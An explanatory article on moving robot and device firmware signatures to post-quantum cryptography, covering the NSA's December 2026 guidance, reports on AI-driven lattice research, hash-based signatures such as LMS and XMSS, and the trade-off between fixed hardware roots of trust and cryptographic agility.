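Most digital signatures today rely on calculations that ordinary computers cannot reverse in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could reverse some of them and derive a maker's private key from the public one. Anyone with that private key could sign altered firmware, and every device that relied on the key pair would accept the firmware.

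On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged owners, operators and vendors of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. It singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, whose algorithms "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). A robot whose old public key is built into a chip may need new hardware, whereas a company can replace its website's encryption with a software update.

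*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. If owners cannot fix an existing system immediately, the NSA wants them to isolate and monitor it. These instructions do not cover ordinary factory or household robots, although the makers of those robots face the same problem.

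#### How urgent is it?

The NSA's announcement called quantum computing and recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. But on the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director concluded in a joint statement that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use, as quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two positions are compatible because a signature that nobody can forge in 2026 may still be too weak for a machine that will be in service in 2040.

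Reports differ on which discovery prompted the warning. Otto connects it to research Anthropic had published two days earlier, which weakened the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards without breaking them in practice. But a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The government has not identified that discovery. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts say there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

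Anthropic's published result also has less bearing on firmware than the headlines suggest, because it concerns ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which rely on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). In slides on the NSA's approved algorithms, Stern (2026) lists two other methods for signing firmware, LMS and XMSS, which rely on hash functions.

A simplified version shows how a signature can use only a hash function, H. To sign a single bit, the maker first chooses two secret numbers, s₀ and s₁, and publishes H(s₀) and H(s₁). To sign a 1, the maker reveals s₁, and anyone can check that its hash matches the published value. A forger who wants to sign a 0 would have to find a number whose hash is H(s₀), which the hash function makes impractical. LMS and XMSS extend this idea to whole files and combine many such keys under one public key.

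Each pair of secrets is safe to use only once. If the maker signs a 0 and later a 1 with the same pair, both secrets are public and anyone can sign either bit. A maker that uses LMS or XMSS must therefore keep a reliable record of which keys it has used. If it restores its signing computer from an old backup, it could lose that record and use a key twice.

#### An unchangeable root and a replaceable algorithm

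The NSA also wants systems to have cryptographic agility, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. This means having enough processing power and memory to accept new algorithms later. Agility conflicts with the reason for building a root of trust into the chip, which is to keep intruders from changing it. If the maker can replace the method that verifies signatures, an intruder who can imitate the maker may be able to replace it too.

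A middle option is to build two unrelated signature methods into the chip from the start, such as one hash-based and one lattice-based, and accept firmware only if both signatures are valid. If each method had an independent 1% chance of failing during the robot's lifetime, the chance that both failed would be 0.01%. However, using two methods makes the start-up program larger and adds code to verify, and the mistakes in Caliptra were in that kind of code.
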